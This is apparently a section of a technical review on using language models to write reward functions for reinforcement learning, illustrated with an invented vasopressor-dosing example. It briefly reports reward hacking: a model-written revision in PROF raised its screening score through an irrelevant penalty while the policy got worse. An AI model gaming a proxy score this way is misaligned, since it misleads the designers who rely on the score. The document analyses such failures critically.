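| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, mean | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, mean | LEARN-Opt, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
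| Hovering, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged running, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid running, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On every task, each system's reward functions did worse on average than the one supplied with the simulator, though the best of ten usually did better. Each of those ten was already the best of dozens of programs in a search, so a typical first draft is probably worse still. A team that asks a model for one reward function and uses it should expect poor results.

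The best results do not show that LEARN-Opt could have found the best of the ten unaided, because the researchers identified it with their own measures. They also picked it using the same test runs that they report, which favours lucky results.

The cabinet task looks like a real case of a shared mistake. Eureka's ten searches covered 400 programs, and none of the ten winners matched the original reward. Cardenoso and Caarls blame a gap between the stated goal and the source code the model received, which was the same every time.

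The LEARN-Opt paper also reports a test in which its authors supplied their own measures. The average running speed of the four-legged robot rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation across searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. Hovering also improved, but pole balancing got slightly worse. These results support the advice to have experts set the measures where they can. LEARN-Opt judges a program by how a policy trained on it behaves when run, so it still needs live testing where there is no simulator.

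### Cheaper and newer models

Most of these results come from old or small models. Ma and colleagues used a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Replacing it with GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but the rewards still matched or beat the human-written ones on most IsaacGym tasks. LEARN-Opt's main results come from GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. Cardenoso and Caarls also tried GPT-4.1 mini, two Gemini 2.5 Flash models and two Qwen3 models. With almost every model, the average result was below the original reward, but the best of ten runs beat it on four of the five tasks for almost all of them, including the cheapest. Several runs of a cheap model can therefore be better value than one run of an expensive one.

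Reruns of Eureka with newer models suggest that the model's ability matters up to a point. *R^2E* (2026) reran Eureka with different models. On the four-legged running task, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a lighter model, scored 3.89, Qwen3-Max scored 6.59, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.36. The difference between the last two is well within the variation between runs. On a harder task, turning an object in a robotic hand, Qwen3-Coder-Flash scored 0.16 and GPT-5.4 scored 7.90. *RDA* used GPT-5 for its Eureka runs.

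*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the most recent repeat, used Claude Opus 5 to write every reward in a comparison of six published methods, including Eureka. The paper notes that code checks are most useful with weaker models, so a team using a current one can expect fewer crashes. It used only one model, so its results don't show how much the newer model helped. It also warns that the benchmarks are public and may have been in the models' training data. This was less of a concern for Ma and colleagues, because their benchmarks were released around or after GPT-4's training cutoff.

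All of these repeats use simulated robots. The nearest clinical evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who asked GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max for a single sepsis reward each, with no template. In off-policy evaluation, where higher is better, the policy trained on GPT-5's reward scored −28.7 and the one trained on Qwen3-Max's scored −15.2. Their full method scored −12.4 with the older GPT-4. The template may explain the difference, but the full method also chose its reward from a pool, while the newer models each wrote only one. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reward used for scoring, so the ranking partly reflects how well each policy fit that reward's definition of good care.

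## Making the candidates differ and measuring whether they do

Twenty programs offer only one real choice if they all lead to the same policy. Two programs can differ in their code, in how they rank recorded stays, or in the policies they produce when used for training. Differences in code matter only if they change the rankings or the policies, because training uses only the numbers a program returns.

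### Different code, same best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a change that a designer can make to any reward without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state a score Φ, called a potential, and adds the discounted change in that score to the reward:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. This change is called potential-based shaping. Along a trajectory of T steps, the added terms cancel except for γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the task has no fixed end, the last-state term shrinks towards zero. The first-state term remains, but no action can change the state a patient started in. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the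 best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change can alter the best policy in some environments.

Suppose the vasopressor program distinguishes only two states, a pressure below 65 mmHg and a pressure on target, with γ at 0.9. One candidate gives a point for every hour that ends on target. Another gives 10 points when the pressure reaches the target and subtracts 10 when it falls below it. Both also subtract twice the dose, but the table omits this penalty.

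| Pressure during the hour | Hourly program | Crossing program |
|---|---|---|
| Stays below 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises to target | 1 | 10 |
| Stays on target | 1 | 0 |
| Falls below 65 | 0 | −10 |

The crossing program is the hourly program with a potential of 10 for being on target and 0 for being below. For an hour that stays on target, for example, the crossing program gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. A clinician might mistakenly think that the hourly program is meant to favor stability and the crossing program is meant to favor rescue.

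Suppose the high dose (0.20) brings a low pressure up to target within an hour and the low dose (0.05) then keeps it there. For a patient who starts below 65, one hour of the high dose followed by the low dose indefinitely earns 8.7 under both programs. The low dose alone, which leaves the pressure low, earns −1 under both.

Xu and colleagues require each candidate to be a shaping term minus a treatment cost. Over a whole stay, the intermediate health scores cancel out, so two candidates with the same cost can favour different policies only if they score the patient's final condition differently. If the stay is long or the discount factor γ is low, that final score counts for little, and the best policy in theory is to give as little treatment as possible. A team that uses this template may therefore have candidates that differ in their code but favour similar policies.

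Equivalent rewards can still produce different policies after training. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping has the same effect on several learning algorithms as changing their initial value estimates. With limited data or training time, those initial estimates may affect the learned policy.

### Same scores on every record, different policies

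Two candidates can also agree on every record and still lead to different policies. Suppose one candidate subtracts twice the dose and another does the same but caps the penalty at one point. If no clinician in the records gave more than 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the two return identical numbers for every recorded hour. But for a dose of 3.0, the first would subtract six points and the second only one, so training a policy on the capped version would discourage that dose much less. Offline methods that keep policies close to recorded doses reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

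*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes such gaps as ambiguity in the data, which may or may not matter for a given application. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that testing a learned reward on held-out data covers only situations like those in the data, and optimising the reward leads the policy into others.

A team can look for hidden disagreements by rerunning every program on recorded hours with the dose replaced by values from 0 to 3. This shows which programs treat high doses differently, though not how patients would have responded to the substituted doses.

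### Where the variety comes from

The easiest way to vary a language model's replies is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes less likely words appear more often. It is probably also the weakest way, because every reply still answers the same request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues note in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) that even a model asked for diverse rewards will express the same idea in different code, such as two versions of a reward for velocity.

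A prompt can ask more forcefully for candidates that differ. *READY* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generates rewards for systems that tune optimisation algorithms. It shows the model the ideas behind all the rewards accepted so far and tells it that the next one "should differ from the existing rewards by at least 95%". The prompt can't enforce that figure, so a team that copies this approach still has to measure the differences. It also has to generate the rewards one after another, and an early idea may influence all the later ones.

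Prompts written for different clinical roles can change what the programs count. A kidney specialist might put urine output first, and a cardiologist heart rhythm. The SEPSISPAM results suggest that these priorities can favour opposite doses. Evidence that role prompts help is indirect, since most studies of generated rewards use simulated robots. A prompt that states the priority and the acceptable trade-off will probably help more than one that only names a specialty. Using several language models may also help if they make different mistakes.

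Models left to revise their own reward functions often change only the weights and keep the same components. Yang and colleagues found this in 75% of the cases they examined in which Eureka's rewards got worse from one round to the next. A team that wants variety should therefore ask the model for new components and set the weights separately.

*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to design rewards for an underwater data-collection task. The model writes one reward component for each requirement the user states, corrects it, and then searches for weights. One round of correction per requirement was enough. The search produced a varied set of rewards to choose among in a later step. These rewards lie on the Pareto front, where improving on one goal means doing worse on another.

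However, many weightings can lead to the same policy. In the earlier example of a bonus for a pressure of 80 or above, the recommended dose changed only when the bonus passed 0.3. Trying every bonus from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.05 gives 13 programs but only two recommended doses. In such a sweep, one program for each recommended dose is enough.

### Evolving separate populations

Eureka builds each round on the best program from the last. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, argue that this discards weaker programs too early, along with any good ideas they contain. Their system spreads its programs over 13 sub-populations. In each of seven rounds, GPT-4 Turbo produces 16 new programs in one of two ways, with equal probability:

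- **Mutation** changes one component of an existing program.
- **Crossover** combines the best components of two programs.

A new program joins its sub-population if its score is at least the sub-population's average, so it doesn't have to beat the best member. Programs also occasionally migrate between sub-populations.

In each round, ten human evaluators each compared 20 pairs of short videos of the trained policies, and an Elo system, as used in chess, converted their choices into scores. A new group of evaluators then compared the best policy from each method. In the table, Eureka with human feedback is a version of Eureka that the researchers adapted to use the same kind of judgements.

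| Source of the reward | Simulated driving | Humanoid running | Robotic hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

A human driver scored 1586. With human feedback, REvolve's lead over Eureka is moderate. Given the 76-point gap in driving, evaluators should prefer REvolve's policy about 61% of the time, and given the 29-point gap in running, about 54%. Each result comes from only two random seeds, because training one round of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 processors.

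In the driving task, mutation and crossover together did better than crossover alone, which did better than mutation alone. Recombining whole components therefore seems more useful than adjusting one at a time. REvolve and Eureka differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much the separate populations contributed.

A hospital cannot copy the scoring, because the evaluators watched policies run in a simulator. But mutation and crossover need only code, so a team could combine the blood-pressure component of one candidate with the kidney component of another. If the team chose parents by their scores on records, the pool would start to fit chance features of those records after several rounds.

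### Using agreement to skip candidates

Yang and colleagues use agreement among programs to decide which ones are worth training. Their system, URDP, asks a language model for 16 programs and gives each component an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − (programs with a matching component) / 16

URDP treats two reward components as matching if their similarity in either wording or meaning exceeds 0.95. A mean pressure component that appears in 12 programs scores 0.25, while a lactate component that appears in only one scores close to 1. When whole programs match, URDP keeps one at random and discards the rest before training. It then tunes the weights of the remaining programs in a simulator, giving more attempts to programs with unusual components.

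Across 35 simulated robot tasks, URDP needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best reward. The saving ranged from 28% on a set of two-handed tasks to 67% on a set of tasks that mostly use a robot arm. Some of it came from better tuning of the weights, but the screening also contributed, since a version without it needed more runs to reach similar success. Stricter screening did harm on one robotic-hand task, where lowering the similarity threshold to 0.9 made URDP discard some good programs and reduced the final success rate.

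*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) describes a related system, CoUR. It scores each component by taking the higher of its similarity in wording and its similarity in meaning, then subtracting that from one. It then asks the model for alternatives to the high-scoring components and keeps the most consistent version. With this step, CoUR needed 20% fewer training iterations on average to reach the same performance.

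URDP explores an unusual component further, while CoUR looks for a more typical version of it. URDP's approach suits a pool meant to contain real alternatives. Yang and colleagues found that components scoring above 0.9 were often ones that human designers had not used. Removing one of them, a penalty on angular velocity, made a robotic-hand policy worse.

Code similarity is a poor guide for a team without a simulator. Reward A and Reward B from the vasopressor example differ only in one number, which is 65 in one and 80 in the other. Written in the same template, they share about 99% of their text, so URDP's screening would keep one at random, even though they lead to doses that differ by a factor of four. URDP can make up for some of these losses by tuning the surviving program in simulation, but a hospital can't. Comparing code also doesn't identify equivalent programs that look different,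 such as the hourly and crossing programs.

### When agreement reflects a shared mistake

Agreement is good evidence when it comes from independent sources. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, suggest grouping similar rewards and argue that larger groups are more likely to be correct, because several methods reached a similar result. They are describing rewards learned with different techniques or from different data. Sixteen replies from one model to one request are much less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

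If the variable list's correlations with death lead all 16 programs to penalise the vasopressor, URDP would give that penalty an uncertainty score near zero, as it would for a component that every clinician would endorse.

The team can test a component that every program contains by repeating the request with another model, or with the correlations removed from the variable list. If the component disappears, the request probably caused it. If it remains, the models may still share a mistaken belief, so clinicians should review the shared components as well as the unusual ones.

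### Measuring the differences

The rank correlation of returns is a simple measure of how similar two candidates are. The team uses every candidate to score several hundred stays that come from the selection part of the records and played no role in writing the requests. Each candidate's returns rank the stays from best to worst, and the team correlates the rankings for every pair of candidates, which makes 190 pairs for twenty candidates. A correlation near 1 suggests a duplicate, though it can also arise because almost any sensible reward ranks survivors above patients who died. Repeating the calculation among survivors alone shows whether the candidates agree on more than survival.

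Shaping can also make equivalent rewards look different. For example, one patient might stay on target for three hours with the low dose, while another spends two hours below 65 on the low dose and then reaches the target with the high dose. The hourly program gives them 2.44 and 0.30, and the crossing program gives them −0.27 and 7.59. The ranking reverses because the potentials for the first and last states don't cancel in such short stays.

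Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping and scale. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, S′ and A stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward from the new state, then subtracts the average reward from the old state and the discounted average over all states. In the two-state example, with both states equally likely and the identical dose costs left out, the crossing program's average reward is 5 from below target, −5 from on target and 0 overall. Its reward for an hour in which the pressure rises to target becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The hourly program's reward for the same hour becomes 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. Under both programs, every hour that ends on target gets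 0.5 and every hour that ends below gets −0.5.

EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a set of steps and calculates the distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that this distance limits how much return a policy trained on one reward can lose when evaluated under the other. The guarantee holds only if the comparison covers the situations that the best policies for both rewards would reach, and hospital records may not cover those situations.

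Because EPIC draws states independently, it also compares reward functions on impossible events, such as a patient going from deep shock to normal readings within an hour. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on inputs so unlike their training data. A readable program can also return absurd values for such events if, for example, it rewards a rapid fall in lactate.

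Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC, a family of distances that accounts for how actions change the state. They use a result that two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and a redistribution of reward among possible outcomes. For example, if a dose raises the pressure half the time, giving two points for success and none for failure is equivalent to giving one point either way. STARC treats these rewards as the same, but EPIC may not.

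One version of STARC converts each reward to

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy and the average is over the states that could follow. STARC then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two converted rewards. Any policy will do, so a hospital could use the clinicians' own, whose returns it can estimate from the records.

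Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward, while EPIC gives neither under their definition of that loss. In their experiments, STARC distances could also track the loss much more closely than EPIC. However, STARC requires a model of how patients respond to each dose, which is hard to estimate because of confounding. EPIC is therefore easier to use as a first check, and STARC is worth adding if the team already has a model it trusts.

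If these measures leave doubt, the team can train a policy on each candidate and count how often the recommended doses differ. It should also train two policies on the same candidate and count how often those differ, because the random starting point alone can change a policy. If two candidates' policies disagree in 12% of hours and two runs on one candidate disagree in 10%, the candidates are effectively the same.

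### When to stop adding candidates

A team can add candidates in small batches, group those that lie close together, and count the new groups each batch adds. A standard estimate of the chance that the next candidate will start a new group is the number of single-member groups divided by the number of candidates. If 20 candidates fall into eight groups and two of those groups have only one member, the chance is about 2 in 20. The estimate applies only to further candidates from the same sources, so a low figure is a reason to try changing the request or the model before ending the search.

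URDP's prompts contain a similar rule. If the standard deviation of the programs' uncertainty scores is below 0.05 and their range is below 0.1, the recommendation is to end the current line of revision and explore new combinations of components. A hospital team could reasonably stop when two substantially different requests in a row add no new group, since each extra candidate adds training time.

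The team then keeps one program from each group. If the members differ only by shaping, the clearest one is usually good enough. If they agree on the records but treat unrecorded doses differently, clinicians should choose which to keep, because the records can't be used to decide between them.

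## Screening candidates on recorded trajectories without training a policy

After removing duplicates, a team might have eight candidates left out of twenty. Training a policy on each one takes time, and it is difficult to estimate from records how well those policies would do. The team can first run each candidate over recorded stays, add up the rewards in each stay to get its return, and check whether the stays that went better have higher returns. This takes minutes, and a candidate that gives higher returns to deaths than to recoveries is probably not worth training on. Versions of this test differ mainly in how they decide that one trajectory is better than another.

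### Correlating return with outcome

A team that has fixed a yardstick can use it to score how well each stay went, then correlate the scores with the returns. The table shows five invented patients' scores on the vasopressor yardstick (one point for survival to 90 days and up to half a point for time without organ support). It also shows their undiscounted returns over the first 72 hours, without the dose penalty, under Reward A (65 mmHg or above) and Reward B (80 or above).

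| Stay | At 90 days | Days without organ support | Yardstick | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alive | 6 | 1.43 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | Alive | 5 | 1.36 | 64 | 30 |
| 3 | Alive | 3 | 1.21 | 48 | 40 |
| 4 | Dead | 4 | 0.29 | 52 | 35 |
| 5 | Dead | 1 | 0.07 | 20 | 5 |

The rank correlation compares each stay's position in the two orderings. If d is the difference in position and n is the number of stays, then without ties it is

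1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For Reward A the squared differences add up to 4, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. For Reward B they add up to 18, for a correlation of 0.1, mostly because the healthiest patient spent little time above 80 mmHg. Ranks suit this test because candidates use different scales and a single penalty of 100 points would dominate an ordinary correlation.

Five stays are far too few for a real decision. With the 3,000 patients set aside for selecting rewards, a candidate unrelated to the outcome would usually have a correlation within 0.04 of zero, so chance is a minor problem. A more serious problem is that a correlation can be real without reflecting anything a policy could improve.

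### PROF's dominance score

Sometimes the records don't include an outcome for each trajectory, but one trajectory is known to be good. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) scores candidate reward functions in this situation by assuming that an expert's trajectory should earn at least as much reward as any other recorded trajectory and more than a noisy copy of itself.

The calculation starts with a threshold slightly above the expert's return:

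λ = R(expert) + 0.01 × |R(expert)|

An expert return of 200 gives a threshold of 202, and a return of −200 gives −198. The 1% margin allows for other recorded trajectories that are as good as the expert's. If there are several expert trajectories, the threshold is calculated from the lowest return among them.

Sun and colleagues then make 10,000 copies of the expert trajectory and add random noise to the observations and actions. The noise has a standard deviation equal to 5% of the standard deviation along the trajectory. They leave the last step unchanged, because noise there could turn a success into a failure. The dominance score is the average of two shares:

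S = ½ × (share of recorded trajectories with return ≤ λ + share of noisy copies with return < λ)

If 90 of 100 recorded trajectories and 40 of 50 noisy copies fall below the threshold, the score is ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

PROF uses the score to revise rewards as well as to choose among them. GPT-4o writes five candidates. It then receives the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones, explains why the higher-scoring one is better, and writes five revisions of it. The revisions join the pool, and the process can repeat. Finally, PROF uses the highest-scoring reward to label the records for offline training.

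Sun and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot trajectories. They removed the original rewards, trained policies offline on PROF's rewards, and ran the policies in a simulator. A score of 0 on a dataset matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table shows the total score for each group of datasets. SEABO is an earlier method that rewards a recorded step for being close to an expert's.

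| Reward used for training | Walking and running (9 datasets) | Mazes (6) | Robotic hand (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 692.4 | 378.0 | 116.4 |
| SEABO | 713.3 | 400.8 | 153.6 |
| PROF, no revision | 686.4 | 397.8 | 129.2 |
| PROF, one round | 724.8 | 405.8 | 124.4 |
| PROF, two rounds | 719.1 | 409.4 | 150.1 |
| PROF, three rounds | 700.0 | 404.4 | 130.6 |

With the best number of rounds, PROF beat the original reward in every group of datasets. Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 102.3% on the robotic-hand datasets, but much of that comes from datasets with very low baseline scores. On one, the score rose from 0.1 to 0.5, a 400% improvement. The total score for the group rose by 29%.

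The results also depended on information that a hospital would not have. The researchers identified the best number of rounds by running the trained policies in a simulator. On all but the maze tasks, they picked the expert trajectory by its return under the original reward. They compared different numbers of rounds, language models and training algorithms, but not different rules for choosing from the pool, so it is unclear how much the dominance score contributed.

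Performance fell after too many rounds, even though the dominance score could not fall because PROF keeps the best reward found so far. For a simulated two-legged walker, the third round produced a penalty on changes in the torso's height and angle, which Sun and colleagues considered unrelated to the task and called reward hacking. The new reward had a higher dominance score than earlier ones, yet the policy's performance was 77.8, down from 82.4 after the first round. This may be because adding separate noise at each step makes the noisy copies of a trajectory jerkier, so a penalty on sudden changes lowers their returns whether or not smoothness matters.

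Another weakness is that the 1% margin grows with the expert's return, so adding a constant reward at every step can hide a candidate's mistakes. Suppose the expert earns 100 points over 100 steps and a worse trajectory of the same length earns 120. The threshold is 101, so the worse trajectory counts against the candidate. If the candidate also gave 100 points at every step, the returns would be 10,100 and 10,120 and the threshold would be 10,201, so the mistake would no longer count. A candidate that gives exactly one point at every step gets a perfect score of 1 if all the trajectories have the same length. Subtracting each candidate's average reward per step before scoring it would reduce that score to 0.5.

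Choosing the expert trajectory is harder in a hospital than in a simulator. Simulated runs of one task start from similar positions, but patients arrive in very different conditions. The patient whose stay had the best outcome may have been the least ill, and the score would then favour rewards that suit such patients.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The metric from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that compares a reward function with people's preferences is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

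σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order.
- Q is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function.
- Y₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the person's judgement.

The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Suppose clinicians rank the five stays above in the same order as the yardstick. Five stays form ten pairs. Reward A orders eight of them correctly and reverses two, so its coefficient is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Reward B orders five correctly and reverses five, so its coefficient is 0. A reward for survival alone orders six pairs correctly and ties the other four, which gives 6 / √(10 × 6) = 0.77. It reverses no pairs, but it gives good and poor recoveries the same score, and the ties lower its coefficient.

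The coefficient can also compare gambles, which matters when a reward function has the right order but the wrong proportions. In the paper's self-driving car example, a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50, which is the order most people would choose. But a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. With the gamble included, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and the coefficient is 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 points for staying parked to rank above the gamble.

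A team could ask clinicians similar questions, such as whether they would accept a 5% higher risk of death for a shorter time on a ventilator. Rankings of individual stays cannot show whether the penalty for death is large enough, because even a very small penalty can rank stays that end in death last.

People can rank fewer trajectories if the trajectories are varied. In a version of the food-and-water grid, coefficients based on 12 trajectories closely matched those based on 1,200. The researchers had chosen the 12 to show different kinds of behaviour, and 12 routine recoveries would be much less useful.

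The paper tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. They saw 12 ranked trajectories from the grid and repeatedly chose which of two reward functions fit the ranking better. When they had only the reward functions to compare, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% with an added chart of the rankings. They also rated their workload lower with the coefficient, at 1.96 out of 7 compared with 3.19 without it.

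These conditions were favourable because the ranking came from the task's own measure of success, which the researchers also used to decide which reward function was better. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing eight weights for a reward that trains a simulated spacecraft to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the return their weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six participants' rewards landed on target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

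The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042) but imprecisely estimated. The second group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, as one complete success and four complete failures would give. Participants with the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

### CARD's test of successes and failures

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CARD. For tasks that can only succeed or fail, CARD checks whether successful trajectories have a higher average reward per step than failed ones. It compares averages rather than totals because a simulated episode often ends once the robot succeeds, so a failed run lasts longer and can accumulate more reward.

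The strict version of the test requires every success to score higher than every failure, but CARD accepts a reward function if more than 80% of the comparisons are correct. Otherwise, CARD skips training and gives the language model that percentage and the details of two trajectories. The final reward functions did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 10 of 12 robot tasks. As with PROF, further revision could reduce performance, which fell considerably on two tasks after a third round. CARD gets its first trajectories by training a policy in a simulator, but a hospital could apply the same check to existing records.

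### When sicker patients get more treatment

All these tests assume that a reward function which gives higher returns to better trajectories will also lead to better decisions. That can fail badly when the sickest patients receive the most treatment. Suppose the records contain 200 patients:

| Patients | Dose given | Survived | Would have survived on dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild | 1 | 95 | 95 |
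| 100 severe | 3 | 60 | 40 |

Consider a reward equal to minus the dose. Patients on the low dose have higher returns, and more of them survived. The correlation between return and survival is

(95 × 40 − 5 × 60) / √(100 × 100 × 155 × 45) = 0.42

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is also 0.42 if the team compares every pair of patients by survival. Yet a policy that maximises this reward gives everyone dose 1. It saves 95 mild patients and 40 severe ones, or 135 in total, which is 20 fewer than the 155 the clinicians saved.

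PROF's score can be even more misleading. Suppose every patient gets a constant dose for the same length of time, and the expert trajectory comes from a patient with a mild illness who survived. Under the harmful reward, no recorded patient has a higher return than this one. The noise is based on how much the dose varies, so the noisy copies keep the same constant dose. The harmful reward therefore gets a perfect score of 1.

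The tests can also reject a good reward. One such reward gives one point for the correct dose, which is 1 for mild patients and 3 for severe ones. Every patient in these records received the correct dose, so they all have the same return. That return has no correlation with survival, and a check for constant rewards would discard the reward. But a policy trained on it would continue the treatment that saved 155 people.

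The candidates and the test can easily share this fault. The drug's correlation with death can lead a language model to write a penalty for the drug, and the same correlation then makes that penalty look justified during screening. Using separate patients for writing the candidates and screening them does not help, because clinicians give more of the drug to sicker patients in both groups.

A team can correct for part of this by comparing patients of similar severity. Suppose 20 of the 100 severe patients had received dose 1 and eight of them had survived, while the other 80 had received dose 3 and 48 of them had survived. The correlation would still be positive (0.29) across all 200 patients, but it would be −0.16 among the severe patients alone, which correctly counts against the reward. The team can calculate the correlation within each severity group and average the results, giving more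 weight to larger groups.

This adjustment is impossible in the original example because every mild patient got dose 1 and every severe patient got dose 3, so returns do not vary within either group. The records contain no evidence about what dose 1 does to severe patients, so any estimate from a statistical model would come from the model's assumptions.

Adjustment also fails if the records omit whatever guided the clinicians. Suppose they gave dose 1 to the 20 severe patients who looked strongest, for reasons nobody wrote down, and 14 of them survived. The correlation among severe patients would then be 0.08, and the harmful reward would look slightly beneficial again. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

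The team should also use severity measurements from before treatment, because later ones may reflect the drug's effects. If the drug saves people by raising their blood pressure, comparing only patients who reached the same pressure hides the benefit. But clinicians keep adjusting the dose as a patient's condition changes, so severity at admission cannot account for a dose increase on the third day. Comparing shorter stretches of treatment helps, although the team then needs some way to judge how each stretch went.

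### Long stays and different starting points

A candidate can also get a misleading result because stays vary in length. Suppose it adds one point per hour. A patient who recovers and leaves after 48 hours gets 48 points from this bonus, and one who dies after 240 hours gets 240. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 38 and 91, so the longer stay still has the higher return. The original reward for the simulated walker in PROF's experiments includes such a constant bonus. It makes sense there because the walker's run ends early if it falls, but many patients leave intensive care early because they are better.

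An hourly penalty can make an early death score higher than a later discharge. At one point per hour, a patient who dies after six hours loses six points, and one who goes home after 72 hours loses 72.

Correlation with outcome can miss these mistakes. If most deaths on a ward happen in the first day, survivors have longer stays, so the hourly bonus correlates with survival. CARD's per-step average also misses them, because a constant bonus adds the same amount to every undiscounted average. The candidate passes, but training maximises total return, so the policy still gains by prolonging stays. CARD's published formula discounts the rewards before dividing by length, which favours shorter stays. The same bonus then averages 0.80 for the 48-hour stay and 0.38 for the 240-hour one.

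Scoring every patient over the same period, such as seven days, is safer. The team can give the full bonus for hours after a patient has gone home and nothing for hours after death, so that the bonus rewards being alive. It has to use the same rule in training, or the policy will learn from a different reward than the one the team tested.

Potential-based shaping affects comparisons between patients who start in different conditions. The hourly and crossing programs from the vasopressor example differ only by shaping. Suppose one patient starts on target and stays there on the low dose. Another starts below target, gets the high dose for one hour and then stays on target with the low dose. If both continue indefinitely and γ is 0.9, the returns are as follows.

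| Patient | Hourly program | Crossing program |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on target | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| Starts below target | 8.7 | 8.7 |

The hourly program scores the first patient slightly higher, while the crossing program scores the second much higher. Screening by correlation with outcome could therefore accept one program and reject the other, even though both favour the same treatment. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that, for tasks without a fixed end, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of trajectories only if they have the same distribution of starting states.

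Comparing patients who arrived in similar condition solves this problem and also helps with confounding by severity. If a team makes only one adjustment, it should probably be this one. For stays that end within a few hours, the team also has to remove the shaping term for the patient's final state.

### A close match on the records can still fail

Suppose a perfect reward existed and a candidate differed from it by an average of ε points per recorded hour. Whether that is close enough depends on how often each combination of state and dose appears in the records. If a combination makes up a share d of the recorded hours, the candidate's average error there is at most ε/d, since a larger error would push the overall average above ε.

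If every possible combination has a share of at least d, the candidate can overestimate or underestimate a policy's return by at most ε/(d(1 − γ)). Training might choose a policy that the candidate overestimates by this amount over one that it underestimates by the same amount. The return lost under the perfect reward is therefore at most

2ε / (d(1 − γ))

This bound assumes that the reward depends only on the state and dose, and that training finds the candidate's best policy. With 20 equally common combinations of state and dose, γ = 0.9 and an average error of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.4 points, which is small if a good policy earns about nine.

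The guarantee becomes useless when some combinations are rare. If one appears in only 1 hour out of 10,000, keeping the loss below 0.4 would require an average error of two millionths of a point. Suppose a patient received a dose of 3.0 in one of those hours, and the candidate gives it 5 points while the perfect reward gives −5. The average error is again only 0.001, and the candidate ranks the recorded stays almost perfectly. But the policy that maximizes the candidate reward may give that dose every hour. For combinations that never appear, such as severe patients on dose 1 in the earlier example, the records place no limit on the error.

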